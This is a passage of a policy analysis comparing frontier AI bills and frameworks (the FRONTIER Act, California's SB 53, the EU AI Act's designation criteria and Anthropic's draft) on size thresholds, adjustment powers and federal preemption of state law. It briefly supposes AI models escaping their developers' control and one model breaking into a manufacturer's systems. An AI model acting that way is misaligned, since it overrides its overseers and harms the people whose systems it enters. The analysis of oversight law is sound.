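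| Anthropic's June framework | Very large models | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |

The spending tests would change who has the heavier duties. A laboratory that earns $60 million in three years but spends $2 billion would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, whereas under SB 53 it stays in the lighter tier. If the Kill Switch Act's revenue test works as described, it could instead exempt the most advanced model on the market in its first months, because a new system has no prior-year revenue.

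All of these proposals still require a large model, so none is fully developer-based. A fully developer-based rule would apply a company's framework to every model it makes once the company spends enough. The strongest objection is that this rule would still not cover the start-up with the low-compute agent or the ten-person company. Supporters may think this gap is justified because it spares start-ups, but outsiders also watch these companies least.

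Anthropic's draft lists a model's escape from its developer's control as a danger. But the government could block a model only if such an escape, a cyberattack or a biological weapon posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to persuade a federal judge. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale.

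### Moving the thresholds

Legislators will get some of these numbers wrong, so it matters who can correct them. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission adjust the compute threshold through a delegated act, and add benchmarks and indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 52(4) similarly lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period.

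The Commission could use the second power to clarify point (e). It might specify, for instance, that an assessment of autonomy covers a model with the tools customers commonly connect to it, and compares it with the leading models on the same tasks. That would help with the payments agent and low-compute models. It would not solve the measurement problems, and it would give officials more discretion over cases that providers already find hard to predict.

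Delegated acts are also legally limited to changing non-essential elements of a law, and who carries its duties is an essential element. The Commission could therefore clarify when a model is autonomous enough to matter for designation, but it probably couldn't make the software company behind the payments agent the model's provider. For now, the Commission has given work on the designation criteria a low priority.

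The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to consider every two years whether to raise them. The bill requires the official to choose levels that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, so the official could not adjust it to account for them.

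The sponsors may reasonably want to reassure small companies that the law won't reach them later without a vote in Congress. But the bill already protects them in another way, since any change would apply only to future obligations and take effect at least 180 days after publication. The same notice period could apply to a lower threshold.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act has a stronger incident rule, but it would also restrict the states. As introduced, section 9 would bar them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that SB 53 would survive because it came first, but most people debating the bill in Washington assume it wouldn't.

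The ban protects anyone who trains or owns an AI model, while the bill's own duties start at 10^26 operations. The ten-person company would therefore have no duties under federal law, and a state couldn't require it to report when its model broke into a manufacturer's systems. The ban might not protect the software company if it is "solely a deployer", in which case a state could regulate its payments agent. The company would lose that status if it fine-tuned a model of its own.

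The introduced text would also displace state law before the federal replacement is ready, which the Institute for Security and Technology warned in June could leave a gap. The ban has no delayed start date, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open a reporting channel, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

The bill grew out of a broader June draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because of its sweeping effect on state law. The draft also included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has none, although an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a model has escaped.

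Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November, she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then cover small developers, or count connected thefts together, without waiting for Congress. The tech industry objects that companies would still face different rules in different states. One trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

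None of the federal proposals was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, and a September copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it there. Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December Trahan was planning to widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. She had not published the new text by late November. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.
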